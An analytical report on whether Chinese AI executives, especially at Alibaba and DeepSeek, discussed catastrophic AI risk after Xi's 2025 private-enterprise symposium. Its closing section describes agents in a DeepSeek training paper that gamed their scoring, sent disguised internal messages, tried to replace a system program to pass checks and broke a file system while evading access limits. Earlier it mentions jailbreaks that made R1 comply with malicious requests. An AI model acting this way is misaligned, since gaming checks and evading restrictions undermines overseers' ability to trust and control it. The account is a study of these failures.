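In his speech, Xi also told entrepreneurs how to behave. A company can easily check whether it has met some of the duties he listed, such as obeying labour law and keeping its accounts in order. It is much harder to know whether its founder has been patriotic enough or holds what Xi called correct values.

The official summary of the speech, translated by Geopolitechs, also calls on firms to contribute to national aims such as technological innovation, rural revitalization and more balanced regional growth. China Policy took Xi to mean that private companies must find their role within the state's strategic objectives. Article 2 of the new law similarly puts the promotion of private business under the Party's leadership and requires it to keep to the "correct political direction".

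Such vague duties give officials a reason to withdraw favour without breaking a promise. They also encourage executives to show loyalty in public, which is safer than waiting for someone to question it. In an interview after the symposium, quoted by Loeb & Loeb, Wang Xing, the founder of the delivery company Meituan, promised to study the spirit of Xi's speech, to "actively embrace new technologies such as artificial intelligence" and to expand overseas. Wang may have meant all of it, since these were sensible plans for a delivery company. But his remarks show what a safe public response sounded like in early 2025, and in them he mentioned AI only as something to adopt.

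The duties do not forbid founders from discussing catastrophic risk, and a founder could present the subject as part of social responsibility. But Xi asked entrepreneurs to innovate and support national strategy, and a founder who called for slower AI development would have had to explain how that was compatible with those requests.

### How analysts read it

The day after the symposium, China Daily's *Private economy eyes robust growth amid policy support* (2025) quoted analysts and executives who saw a clear signal of support. Loeb & Loeb agreed that Ma's presence suggested a sharp policy reversal, but thought it too early to judge the effects. Since then, observers have disagreed about how long the support will last and what it depends on.

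Those who see a lasting change mostly cite the law. Xu (2025), in *A Great Leap Forward*, calls it a structural reform that does more than put existing policy into law, because it gives private business a place in the constitutional order. Wang Liming thinks it will give entrepreneurs a more stable and transparent legal environment. A law is harder to reverse than a speech, and this one commits the state in writing to equal treatment. But Horsley's objections are strong, because the law gives firms few ways to hold officials to that commitment.

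Another reading is that Beijing needed private firms because growth was slow and the United States was putting pressure on Chinese technology. RIETI argued that the meeting was meant to make entrepreneurs more willing to invest, and to show private firms leading in fields where American restrictions had made China develop its own technology. This explains the timing well, since Xi's symposiums in 2018 and 2025 both came when trade tension was high and confidence was low, and his July 2020 meeting with business leaders came during the pandemic. If this reading is right, Beijing's favour could fade once the economy recovers, and founders could take some reassurance from the poor investment figures, which would mean that Beijing still needed them in late 2026.

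The Diplomat's *China's First Law to Promote Private Enterprise* (2025) puts more weight on obedience, arguing that private enterprise is welcome only as long as it serves the Party's political objectives. The guest list supports this view, since makers of chips, robots and batteries were prominent and property developers were absent. The duties in Xi's speech and Article 2 of the law also support it. This view also best explains how Beijing could encourage one industry while restricting another, as it did between 2020 and 2022.

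The last two explanations are compatible, and together they explain more of the evidence than a lasting change does. Economic need explains why Xi courted private firms when he did, and usefulness to the state explains which firms he courted. An AI founder who accepted both explanations would have felt fairly safe running the company in 2025. Whether it was also safe to warn about AI would have depended on how useful the leadership found such warnings, and nothing Xi said at the symposium answered that.

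## Did the entrepreneurs who met Xi speak more freely about AI risk afterwards?

In the 17 months after the symposium, executives from the companies Xi had invited often talked about AI, mostly to promote it. Some made bigger claims for it than before. DeepSeek aside, none of the nine remarks compared below contains a warning of catastrophic risk.

Some kinds of AI risk are safer to raise than others, so the comparison separates catastrophic risk, jobs, misuse (using AI to do harm, such as fraud) and security (protecting data and computer systems). Promotion means presenting AI mainly as an opportunity. The sorting is rough, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

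### What the companies had already promised

Several of the companies had signed promises about AI safety before the symposium. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" refers to the most capable models). According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework explaining how it measured severe risks, what level it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

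The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu, a Beijing company that builds large language models. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies, and cautions that those companies may have been interested even though they didn't sign.

Seven months later 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic version, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They made six promises:

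- Put a named person and a specialist team in charge of safety, set risk baselines, and take suitable precautions when releasing open models.
- Have testers attack each model to find its weaknesses before releasing or updating it.
- Protect training data, business secrets and users' privacy.
- Secure the hardware and software that models run on, and prepare for emergencies.
- Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
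- Research the risks of new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user).

Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Ant, Baidu, Zhipu and DeepSeek signed. Xiaomi, Unitree and the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, whose heads were also at the symposium, were not among the first signatories. The phrase about uncontrollable elements is the closest the text comes to mentioning loss of control. Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek had accepted that phrase two months before their founders met Xi.

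The Chinese text has no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds. Singer suggests that such thresholds may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI and not repeating its crackdown on technology companies.

Signing was a weak test of how freely companies could speak, because officials backed the project. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and a think tank under the ministry announced the commitments. Companies also had a practical reason to take part, because the alliance's earlier recommendations had become the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to Singer. But the commitments show that AI safety was not a forbidden subject in December 2024. An executive whose company had signed could have cited these officially backed commitments when raising the subject.

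Two more Chinese model developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments. MLex (2025) reported their addition on 7 February, ten days before Xi met the entrepreneurs, so the symposium can't have prompted it.

The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were slow to deliver the frameworks they had promised. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes them among the companies that had signed without publishing one, along with France's Mistral. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and none was Chinese.

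### Alibaba's three voices

Alibaba offers the best comparison over time because its leaders spoke about AI both before and after the symposium. They include founder Jack Ma, chief executive Eddie Wu and chairman Joe Tsai.

Ma's last reported speech on AI before the symposium was on 8 December 2024, when he spoke to Ant about its next 20 years. According to Chen, he predicted that AI would bring changes "far beyond the imagination" and an era greater than the internet's. He also said that Ant had benefited from criticism.

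Ma sounded more cautious on 10 April 2025, when he told staff at Alibaba's cloud computing unit that AI should serve people and make their lives better, not replace them (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba’s Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans*). The Star's *Alibaba founder Jack Ma calls for responsible AI amid its wide adoption* (2025) described the appeal as a response to growing public concern about how fast AI was progressing. Ma also said that AI should protect the human world (Chen, 2025, *AI Should Serve, Not Replace Humans, Alibaba’s Jack Ma Says*).

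Of the three Alibaba leaders, only Ma changed his tone in a way that could count as speaking about risk, and the change was small. His remark about replacing people is closest to a concern about jobs. His remark about protecting the human world could mean something larger, but in the reports he doesn't name a threat or a way to prevent one. He also didn't need much freedom to say it, because the December commitments, which Alibaba had signed, already promised to keep AI "people-centered".

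In January 2026, Ma told a rural education charity in an online speech that the question was now how to teach children to use AI well, rather than whether to use it, according to TechNode (2026). He wanted schools to stop making pupils compete with machines at calculation and memorisation. He said AI posed challenges for rural schools, but treated it mainly as an opportunity to improve teaching.

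Tsai's message changed less. In earlier promotional remarks published by Alizila, Alibaba's news site, he described AI as a way to increase cloud revenue and said the company was about growth. He was still promoting Alibaba on 18 June 2026, when he told the VivaTech conference in Paris that it was investing across the whole AI industry rather than betting on one part of it, according to *‘We’re all in’* (Ye, 2026).

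Wu's language changed most. On 20 February 2025, three days after the symposium, he presented Alibaba's results and said the company wanted to develop AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Fortune (2025) noted that he did not explain how AGI would make money, and Wu said the business models were not clear to anybody yet. Seven months later, he predicted AI that would surpass people altogether.

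### Superintelligence without the danger

Wu gave that speech on 24 September 2025 at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. The full text is in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). He called AGI inevitable and said it would free people from 80% of routine work but would be only a step towards superintelligence, which he expected to help with medicine, clean energy and interstellar travel.

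He described three stages. In the first, AI learns from the text people have put online and becomes able to converse and reason. In the second, which he thought had already begun, people set the goals and AI pursues them by using tools and writing code. He called the third stage self-iteration. AI would learn directly from the physical world instead of from human summaries of it, then build its own training infrastructure, improve its data and upgrade the design of its models. Each round of action and feedback would make it more capable, until it surpassed people.

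Someone worried about loss of control could describe the danger in almost the same terms. If an AI system can redesign itself, the people responsible for it may no longer be able to predict or correct what it does. Wu treated self-improvement as a milestone and did not discuss how anyone would check or stop such a system. Towards the end, he asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He answered that Alibaba was optimistic and suggested that each person might one day have the equivalent of 100 AI chips working for them.

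The speech shows why bold talk about AGI is poor evidence that executives were free to talk about danger. An executive who predicts superintelligence is also predicting enormous demand for computing, which Alibaba sells. Wu used the forecast to explain a three-year investment plan of 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) and a tenfold rise in the energy use of Alibaba's data centres between 2022 and 2032. If he had added that the technology might escape human control, investors and regulators could reasonably have asked why Alibaba was building it so fast.

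In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, the writer Afra treats Wu's speech as more than salesmanship and considers Wu, who rarely spoke in public, the first leader of a major Chinese technology company to preach superintelligence seriously. Afra writes that after Ma's troubles in 2020, large Chinese companies stopped describing grand futures and talked about compliance and stability instead, and many founders were afraid of saying the wrong thing. Wang Xing of Meituan came under scrutiny after he posted a Tang dynasty poem that readers took as a veiled criticism of the state.

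If Afra is right, executives had regained the confidence to make sweeping predictions in public, but the symposium may not explain the change. Afra dates the shift in mood to DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the month before the symposium. Wu was also already talking about AGI at the same conference in September 2024, when he said the world was still in the early stages of the change it would bring, according to Geopolitechs (2024).

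Commercial motives may explain the speech better than either event. In the introduction to Afra's essay, the editor accepts that Wu seemed sincere but gives more weight to the jump in Alibaba's share price after its cloud business grew and it renewed its spending pledge. Investors around the world were rewarding companies that made big promises about AI. Wu repeated the three-stage account on 7 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, and Zhang (2025) reports that he again used it to argue for large-scale computing infrastructure.

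### The other guests

Wang Xingxing of Unitree, one of the six entrepreneurs who spoke at the symposium, joined a panel at the same Wuzhen conference. According to Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, which gives most of the discussion, he said that robots had started to feel like science fiction becoming real, and that a general model for controlling them might itself be AGI. When the moderator asked about challenges, he talked about engineering. He said that makers build their robots differently, so data from one machine often does not suit another, and that the industry has not even agreed on where to put the cameras.

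Others on the panel raised dangers, so the setting does not explain why Wang left them out. Huang Xiaohuang, whose company Many Core makes design software, said it was worrying that large models were reducing the number of creative office jobs. Feng Ji, who runs the video game company Game Science, saw a huge risk in a few companies gaining control of AI and using it to push others around. DeepSeek's representative went further than either. Wang may have just answered what he was asked, since the moderator's earlier questions to him were about why humanoid robots were hard to build and which technologies would come next.

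In March 2025, weeks after the symposium, Lei Jun of Xiaomi proposed as a deputy to China's national legislature that the authorities do more to stop people from misusing AI to copy faces and voices. This kind of misuse was fairly safe to raise, because China already regulated deepfakes and Lei was asking officials to pursue an aim they shared.

In June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave an interview to People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. He talked mostly about chips and basic research and was confident about China's prospects in AI, so the interview counts as promotion. An executive was also unlikely to test the limits of what he could say there, since Party editors decide what the newspaper prints.

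### The joint promises, revised

The companies' shared promises also changed after the symposium. At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the state-backed think tank behind the December commitments and several partners released CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that China presents as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

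The framework keeps the first five promises of December 2024 almost word for word and adds a seventh, on international cooperation. The sixth promise in December was to study bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. The new version drops all three and instead has companies assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, and prevent abuse in high-risk situations. The Chinese text likewise uses the word for misuse and has none for loss of control.

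Five months after the symposium, the companies' joint text was clearer about misuse but no longer contained its one reference to control. That could be an accident of drafting, and misuse can be catastrophic too. But the companies did not use an officially approved occasion to say more about AI escaping human direction.

### Executives Xi did not invite

If meeting Xi gave executives more freedom to discuss AI risk, those who did not attend the symposium might have spoken more cautiously. Zhipu's leaders are a useful comparison because their company builds the same kind of model as DeepSeek but was not represented there.

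Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had linked AGI to safety in May 2024, nine months before the symposium, when the company signed the Seoul commitments. In a statement that the UK government published for an international audience, he said that developers must prioritize aligning AI with human values to safeguard "our future in an AI-driven world". He did not describe a catastrophe, but he came closer to the subject than Ma or Wu did in 2025.

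At a Beijing conference on 10 January 2026, Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, speculated that computers' advantages in memory, programming and search might together amount to superintelligence, and that AI might one day be conscious (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Like Wu, he treated both as goals.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, did mention fear at the same event. He quoted an exchange with his company's chatbot, Kimi, in which the argument for continuing was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that people could not let fear stop progress. He had evidently thought about the objection, but he raised it to reject it. ChinaTalk translated only about half of the transcript, so the speakers may have said more about danger than appears in the translation. In his closing talk, the computer scientist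 Zhang Bo described a widespread fear that AI would surpass people and become a new kind of subject in its own right.

The speakers had some room to voice unwelcome opinions at a public conference, at least about competition. Tang warned that China's gap with the United States might be widening, although many people believed that Chinese open models had caught up. The moderator asked Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in three to five years. Lin called that a dangerous question, remarked that speakers at such events were not supposed to pour cold water on everything, and put the chance at 20%.

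In July 2026 Tang took a position that may have conflicted with government policy. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that he argued in a memo that advanced AI should stay open to everyone and that real safety came from broad participation and oversight rather than technological barriers. Reuters had recently reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. However, Tang's memo was addressed to his staff, and openness also suited his company, which had just released a model anyone could download.

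The table compares these remarks. A blank means that the comparison has no remark for that person and period, but the person may still have spoken about AI risk then. Qi Xiangdong, for example, runs a security company, so he very probably said something about threats from AI.

| Executive | Company signed in December 2024 | Before the symposium | After the symposium, to mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
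| Jack Ma, Alibaba | Yes | Dec 2024, Ant: AI will bring a greater era (promotion) | Apr 2025, staff meeting: AI should not replace people (jobs). Jan 2026, education charity: teach children to use AI well (promotion) |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Yes | Sept 2024, Apsara: AGI is at an early stage (promotion) | Feb 2025, company results; Sept 2025, Apsara; Nov 2025, Wuzhen: AGI, then superintelligence (promotion) |
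| Joe Tsai, Alibaba | Yes | Earlier remarks: AI as a source of growth (promotion) | June 2026, VivaTech: investing across the industry (promotion) |
| Pony Ma, Tencent | Yes | | |
| Ren Zhengfei, Huawei | Yes | | June 2025, People's Daily: chips and research (promotion) |
| Lei Jun, Xiaomi | No | | Mar 2025, national legislature: copied faces and voices (misuse) |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | No | | Nov 2025, Wuzhen: robots and AGI (promotion) |
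| Qi Xiangdong, Qi An Xin | No | | |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu (not invited) | Yes | May 2024, Seoul summit: AGI needs safety measures (closest to catastrophic risk) | |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu (not invited) | Yes | | Jan 2026, Beijing: superintelligence (promotion). July 2026, memo: openness brings safety (security) |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot (not invited) | No | | Jan 2026, Beijing: fear must not stop progress (promotion) |

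### How much nine remarks can tell us

Executives from invited companies made nine of the later remarks in the table. None is about catastrophic risk, but nine is a small sample. If a quarter of these executives' public remarks about AI mentioned catastrophic risk, a random selection of nine would still contain none that did about 8% of the time (0.75^9).

The nine remarks are also not a random sample. Six come from Alibaba, including three from Wu. Journalists are more likely to report a spending plan than a cautious aside, and on most of these occasions executives were expected to sell something. The same people may have been franker with officials or with their own safety teams.

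The comparison over time is even weaker because only the Alibaba executives have entries from both before and after the symposium. It can't show whether anyone else spoke differently afterwards. The uninvited executives are too few, and too different from the guests, to show what the guests would have said without the meeting.

The remarks count against the idea that the symposium led executives to give a wave of warnings they had been holding back. Ma, Wu and Tsai had well over a year and several large audiences after the symposium, but in these speeches they talked about subjects other than catastrophic risk.

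Even if executives had warned more about AI risk after the symposium, it would have been hard to show that the symposium was the cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, China put more emphasis on AI as a source of growth but also began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. CnAISDA started work in February 2025, the same month as the symposium. An executive who spoke more freely that spring could have been following those official discussions rather than anything Xi said to entrepreneurs.

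That timing also makes it harder to attribute the executives' reticence to fear alone, since institutions close to the state were taking up the subject while the executives left it out. Commercial interest is a more likely explanation for Wu, who was raising expectations of AI to sell computing. For others, disbelief in AGI may matter more. Afra describes a "faith gap" among Chinese technologists, who constantly use the term AGI without really expecting it to arrive. Afra also sees no Chinese counterpart to the Western figures known for warning about human extinction. Executives who regard AI as a useful tool for factories and shops would have no reason to warn of catastrophe, however freely the government let them speak.

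## What has DeepSeek said about the dangers of AI?

Liang founded DeepSeek to build AGI, which some other executives doubt will arrive. As of early December 2026, however, he had made no known public statement about catastrophic risk. His employees have said more, mostly about jobs. The company's papers talk about harmful answers and about agents that cheat or break things.

| Date | Who | Occasion | Danger discussed |
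|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang | Interview with Waves | A few companies controlling AI |
| January 2024 | Company | Paper on its first large language model | Harmful or illegal answers |
| March 2024 | Chen Deli, researcher | Talk at an Nvidia conference | Models with values that don't suit their users |
| July 2024 | Liang | Interview with Waves | None |
| December 2024 | Company | Joint industry commitments | Several, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |
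| September 2025 | Company | R1 paper in Nature | Harmful answers, and users removing a model's protections |
| November 2025 | Chen Deli | Panel at Wuzhen | Mass unemployment and social disorder |
| May 2026, leaked in July | Liang | Investor meeting (transcript unconfirmed) | None |
| 2026 | Company | V4 paper | No safety section |
| September 2026 | Liu Shengyu, engineer | Personal WeChat post | Changes to his own job |
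| September 2026 | Company, with Liang as an author | Paper on training agents | Agents that cheat or damage systems |

### Interviews and papers before 2025

In his first interview with Waves, Liang explained why High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had founded and which funded DeepSeek, was moving into large language models. His main reason was curiosity. He suspected that human thought might consist largely of language, in which case a language model could lead to AGI. The social danger he raised was that a few companies would end up controlling AI, so he wanted even the makers of small apps to be able to use it cheaply.

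By the second interview, DeepSeek had started a price war among Chinese AI companies. Liang thought AGI might take two, five or ten years, but would come within our lifetimes. He liked mathematics and programming as testing grounds because a computer can check the answers, so a model might become highly intelligent by teaching itself. He treated this as a promising line of research and did not discuss how people would supervise such a model. He said the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money, and that he had no plans to raise funds soon.

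Liang was thus already leaving catastrophic risk out of his interviews before DeepSeek became a national champion and before he met Xi.

DeepSeek tested its models for harmful answers from early on. The paper on its first large language model, *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), describes a safety evaluation in which a team of 20 wrote 2,400 questions on subjects such as discrimination, trade secrets and illegal conduct, and judged nearly all of the model's answers safe. The paper's subtitle contains the word "longtermism", which in Chinese business usually means patience rather than the ethical view that protecting distant future generations should be a priority.

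Two months later, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli gave a talk on value alignment, which means training a model to act in line with human values. Chen proposed separating a model's values from the rest of its training, so that developers could adapt one model to users and societies with different values. He was concerned with whose values a model should follow, which is a different problem from keeping a very capable model under control.

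### The safety report on R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 described training the model to be harmless but gave no results from safety tests. It mentioned that this training lowered one score, on a test of facts in Chinese, where R1 did worse than an earlier model because it refused to answer some questions.

The results appeared in September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo and colleagues. According to Nature's news report, the team added safety details in response to reviewers' comments. So the decision to publish them was not entirely DeepSeek's own, although the company did choose to submit the paper to a journal whose reviewers would ask for such details.

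Guo and colleagues compared R1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on six publicly available safety tests. They also tested with their own questions, in other languages, and with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They rated R1's safety on its own as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They rated it as superior when R1 was used with DeepSeek's risk control system, which screens conversations for dangerous content.

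The better rating applies only to services that run R1 with such a system. Anyone can download R1 and run it without the screening. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that users can also retrain a public model and weaken its protections. They wrote that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable.

That same month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, gave a harsher assessment. It reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center had been asked to assess Chinese AI as a competitor to American AI, so it was not neutral, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

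None of this measured catastrophic risk directly, though instructions for explosives come closer to it than biased answers do. DeepSeek may have gone further in private. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that the company had evaluated its models for "frontier risks", a term AI companies generally use for dangers such as a model copying itself or carrying out cyberattacks. If the report is right, people at the company took these dangers seriously enough to test for them, but DeepSeek has not published the results.

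### Chen Deli at Wuzhen

DeepSeek's bluntest public remarks came in November 2025, when Chen, rather than Liang, represented the company on the Wuzhen panel of six Hangzhou startups, including Unitree. The moderator asked how open models could help AI benefit society. According to the transcript from Geopolitechs, which calls him Victor Chen, he replied that there were more opportunities in the short term but that the risks might be bigger in the long run. He then divided the next 20 years into three periods.

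| Period | What Chen expected | What he wanted technology companies to do |
|---|---|---|
| Next 3 to 5 years | A "honeymoon phase": AI cannot do many jobs alone, but helps people do theirs | Make AI cheap and easy for the public to use |
| 5 to 10 years | AI replaces some jobs and unemployment becomes a risk | Warn people which jobs and skills will go first |
| 10 to 20 years | AI may replace most jobs and shake the social order | Protect human safety and help to rebuild the social order |

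Chen denied that this was alarmism. He argued that the machines of the Industrial Revolution were tools controlled by people, who remained the only intelligent actors. He said people were now inventing intelligence itself, which could become smarter than humans and act independently in society.

People who fear losing control of AI often start from that argument too, but Chen drew a conclusion about work from it. He expected AI to eventually free people from all work, which he thought would fundamentally disrupt society. He said companies must at least protect human safety, but didn't say from what. His remarks are therefore mainly a warning about jobs, even if they hint at a more serious danger.

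Chen also thought that nobody could slow AI down, because some company would always press on. He said that a company could make very large profits from AI only by replacing human labour, and suggested that the technology would have succeeded when it had replaced most jobs. Seven months earlier, Jack Ma had told Alibaba staff that AI should not replace people. Chen, speaking publicly as a representative of DeepSeek, said he expected that it would.

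Later in the discussion he said that AI still could not keep learning from experience as people do, because a model's parameters are fixed once training ends. He expected researchers to solve such problems within 10 to 20 years, and thought progress would become discontinuous once AI crossed certain thresholds. He called himself optimistic about technology but pessimistic about society.

Feng Ji, the video game developer, almost certainly spoke one passage that the transcript attributes to Chen. In it, the speaker advises people not to panic about AI and recommends a channel of AI-made music videos. Feng had just said that AI brought two challenges but had described only one, and the passage begins by finishing that thought and then moves on to "the second issue". Without those lines, Chen's part in the discussion is considerably gloomier.

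### What the V4 paper covers

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major models, the V4 series, with another long technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its table of contents has sections on the models' design, computing systems, training and test results, but none on safety. The main evaluations cover knowledge, reasoning, long documents and agents. DeepSeek also compared V4 with rival models on Chinese writing and office work, and asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether they would use V4 as their main coding model.

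The conclusion does not mention safety either. It uses the phrase "to minimize risk", but this refers to the risk that an ambitious design might not work, which the researchers reduced by keeping components they had already tested. They say they don't fully understand why two of their methods for stabilising training work. Their plans include faster models, images and other media, and longer tasks for agents.

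These models were powerful, yet DeepSeek released them without a published safety evaluation. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek estimated that its reasoning was three to six months behind that of the best closed models. As with R1, anyone could download it. DeepSeek may have tested V4 for dangers without publishing the results, as it reportedly did with earlier models. But its papers did not routinely include a detailed safety report like the one it published in September 2025 after reviewers' comments.

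### The investor transcript

On 22 July 2026, people in the Chinese AI industry began circulating what appeared to be a record of a four-hour meeting Liang had held with investors on 20 May. The full text runs to more than 30,000 Chinese characters, and ifeng Tech published a digest the next day, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). The record is by far the longest account of Liang's thinking since the Waves interviews, and he evidently did not intend it for the public.

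According to the digest, Liang described the route to AGI as a series of steps:

- Chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that R1 already used.
- Agents.
- Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. This is the ability that Chen had said was missing.
- The "singularity", a term that usually means the point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer foresee the results.
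- Embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines.

Liang said that after continual learning, a model could develop its own next version. In 2024 he had hoped that models might teach themselves mathematics and programming. He now expected them to take over at least part of the work of DeepSeek's researchers.

He also promised to keep releasing DeepSeek's models openly, including the strongest. He saw no advantage in keeping them closed. He was not worried about competitors using them, but he did worry that others might not manage to get them running. He did not think AGI was imminent, and said that even if Chinese models could replace foreign ones in 2026, that would not be AGI. DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, which he put at a twentieth of what its American rivals had.

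Together, the roadmap and the promise raise a question about control. If DeepSeek built a model that could design its successor and then released it, nobody could recall the copies that people had already downloaded. Yet ChinaTalk found that the dangers of AGI never come up in the transcript, so the investors didn't raise them either, in four hours of discussion about a company whose stated aim was to build AGI.

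Liang said that the company was acting out of great goodwill towards the world and that its work was useful to humanity in a way that went beyond money. This is the closest the digest comes to an assurance about safety, and it concerns intentions rather than precautions.

The transcript also has a lot about "restraint", which was prominent in coverage such as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). In the digest the word refers to business, though in the context of AI risk it could suggest a willingness to hold back dangerous models. DeepSeek set its prices to recover its costs in ten months, and it did not chase consumers or the latest trends in services for companies. Liang thought this restraint made success more likely.

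DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* noted in October that National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, had obtained a record of the meeting and said an institution involved in DeepSeek's investment had verified it. That is better support than an anonymous document usually has, but the institution is unnamed and its check could have missed small errors or edits, so the general picture is more reliable than any single phrase.

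### What the leak cost

DeepSeek's reaction is further evidence that the transcript is at least broadly genuine. The company had begun a second round of fundraising in mid-July. On 26 July the Taiwanese finance site cnyes relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had told some potential investors the round was on hold, and that agreements due for signing within days would not go ahead. Liang was reportedly unhappy that his remarks on AI competition between the United States and China had become public. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to pause the round over a forgery, which it could have denied.

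By 5 August, the Chinese magazine Caijing was reporting that DeepSeek had already restarted the funding round, hoping to raise 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the investment. The company and its prospective investors now wanted everyone to keep quiet, and some institutions from the earlier talks had not heard that the round had resumed.

DeepSeek raised more money than it had reportedly sought. In November, TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* put the amount at 105.5 billion yuan, citing foreign media, and named Tencent and the battery maker CATL as lead investors. Company registration records from the same month support that figure. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 21.1%, the increase expected if investors had put in 105.5 billion yuan at the 500 billion yuan valuation reported in August (105.5 ÷ 500 = 21.1%).

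The leak delayed the round but does not seem to have lowered DeepSeek's valuation. The reports describe DeepSeek as angry but do not mention officials punishing anyone. They also say Liang was upset about the leak of his remarks on competition with the United States, so the episode is poor evidence of what would have happened if remarks about catastrophe had leaked. He may still have learned that a private conversation with investors can become public.

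### Liu Shengyu's post

In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who had developed a core component of the new V4.1 model, posted an article on his personal WeChat account. Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* reported that he expected AI to catch up with his programming ability within months. He thought he would probably avoid unemployment but might have to change the kind of work he did.

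Ten months earlier, Chen had told the Wuzhen audience that AI would start to replace some jobs in five to ten years. Liu predicted a much shorter timeline, though only for one skill, and he did not expect to be out of work. Chen had also said that companies should eventually warn the public about which jobs would go first. Liu gave roughly that kind of warning, but in his own name and on his own account, and about a highly skilled programmer's career rather than public safety.

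### Did Liang issue a warning?

In October 2026 the Korea Times published the column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Its web page lists "Liang Wenfeng AI safety warning" among the keywords. If Liang had issued such a warning, it would be his first known public statement of that kind.

Thorbecke mentions a recent DeepSeek paper, co-authored by Liang, that "bluntly warns" that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. That description fits *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which DeepSeek submitted on 19 September and which lists Liang last among more than 130 authors. No separate speech, interview or post by him on the subject has come to light. As of early December 2026, he had therefore still not spoken publicly about catastrophic risk.

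The paper contains the most concrete account DeepSeek has published of its own AI systems misbehaving. It describes the infrastructure in which the company trains and tests agents. An agent receives a task and works on it in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. The training program then scores the result and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One unit of the infrastructure runs about 3 million sandboxes a day.

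The supposed warning comes from the sentence "Agent execution is untrustworthy", which is one of seven engineering requirements in a list. Huang and colleagues explain that agents may corrupt files, use up resources or interfere with other programs, so the system has to contain and diagnose these failures. The neighbouring items cover problems such as surges in demand and the memory idle sandboxes use.

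The paper also describes how some agents hunted for the answers to their tasks instead of working them out. They searched logs for leftover solutions, sent internal messages disguised as requests from users, and tried to replace a basic system program to get past checks. After the engineers restricted access to files, one agent tried to get around the new limits and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Others scanned the network for solutions that had already been published.

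Some of the damage was accidental. One agent crashed the core of an operating system by searching every file on the machine. Another, in a security exercise, ran its attack inside its own environment instead of on the intended target.

DeepSeek responded by limiting which files, internal channels and websites agents could access during each task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these controls solve only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour. They call the cheating reward hacking, a standard term for getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Their citations on it include a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, so DeepSeek's engineers know at least some of the Western research on AI safety.

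An agent that looks for a way around a restriction is a small example of what people who worry about loss of control expect from more capable systems. It falls short of full loss of control because people noticed the behaviour and could correct it. DeepSeek published the example without connecting it to loss of control, and Huang and colleagues worry about invalid training results and broken servers, not human survival.

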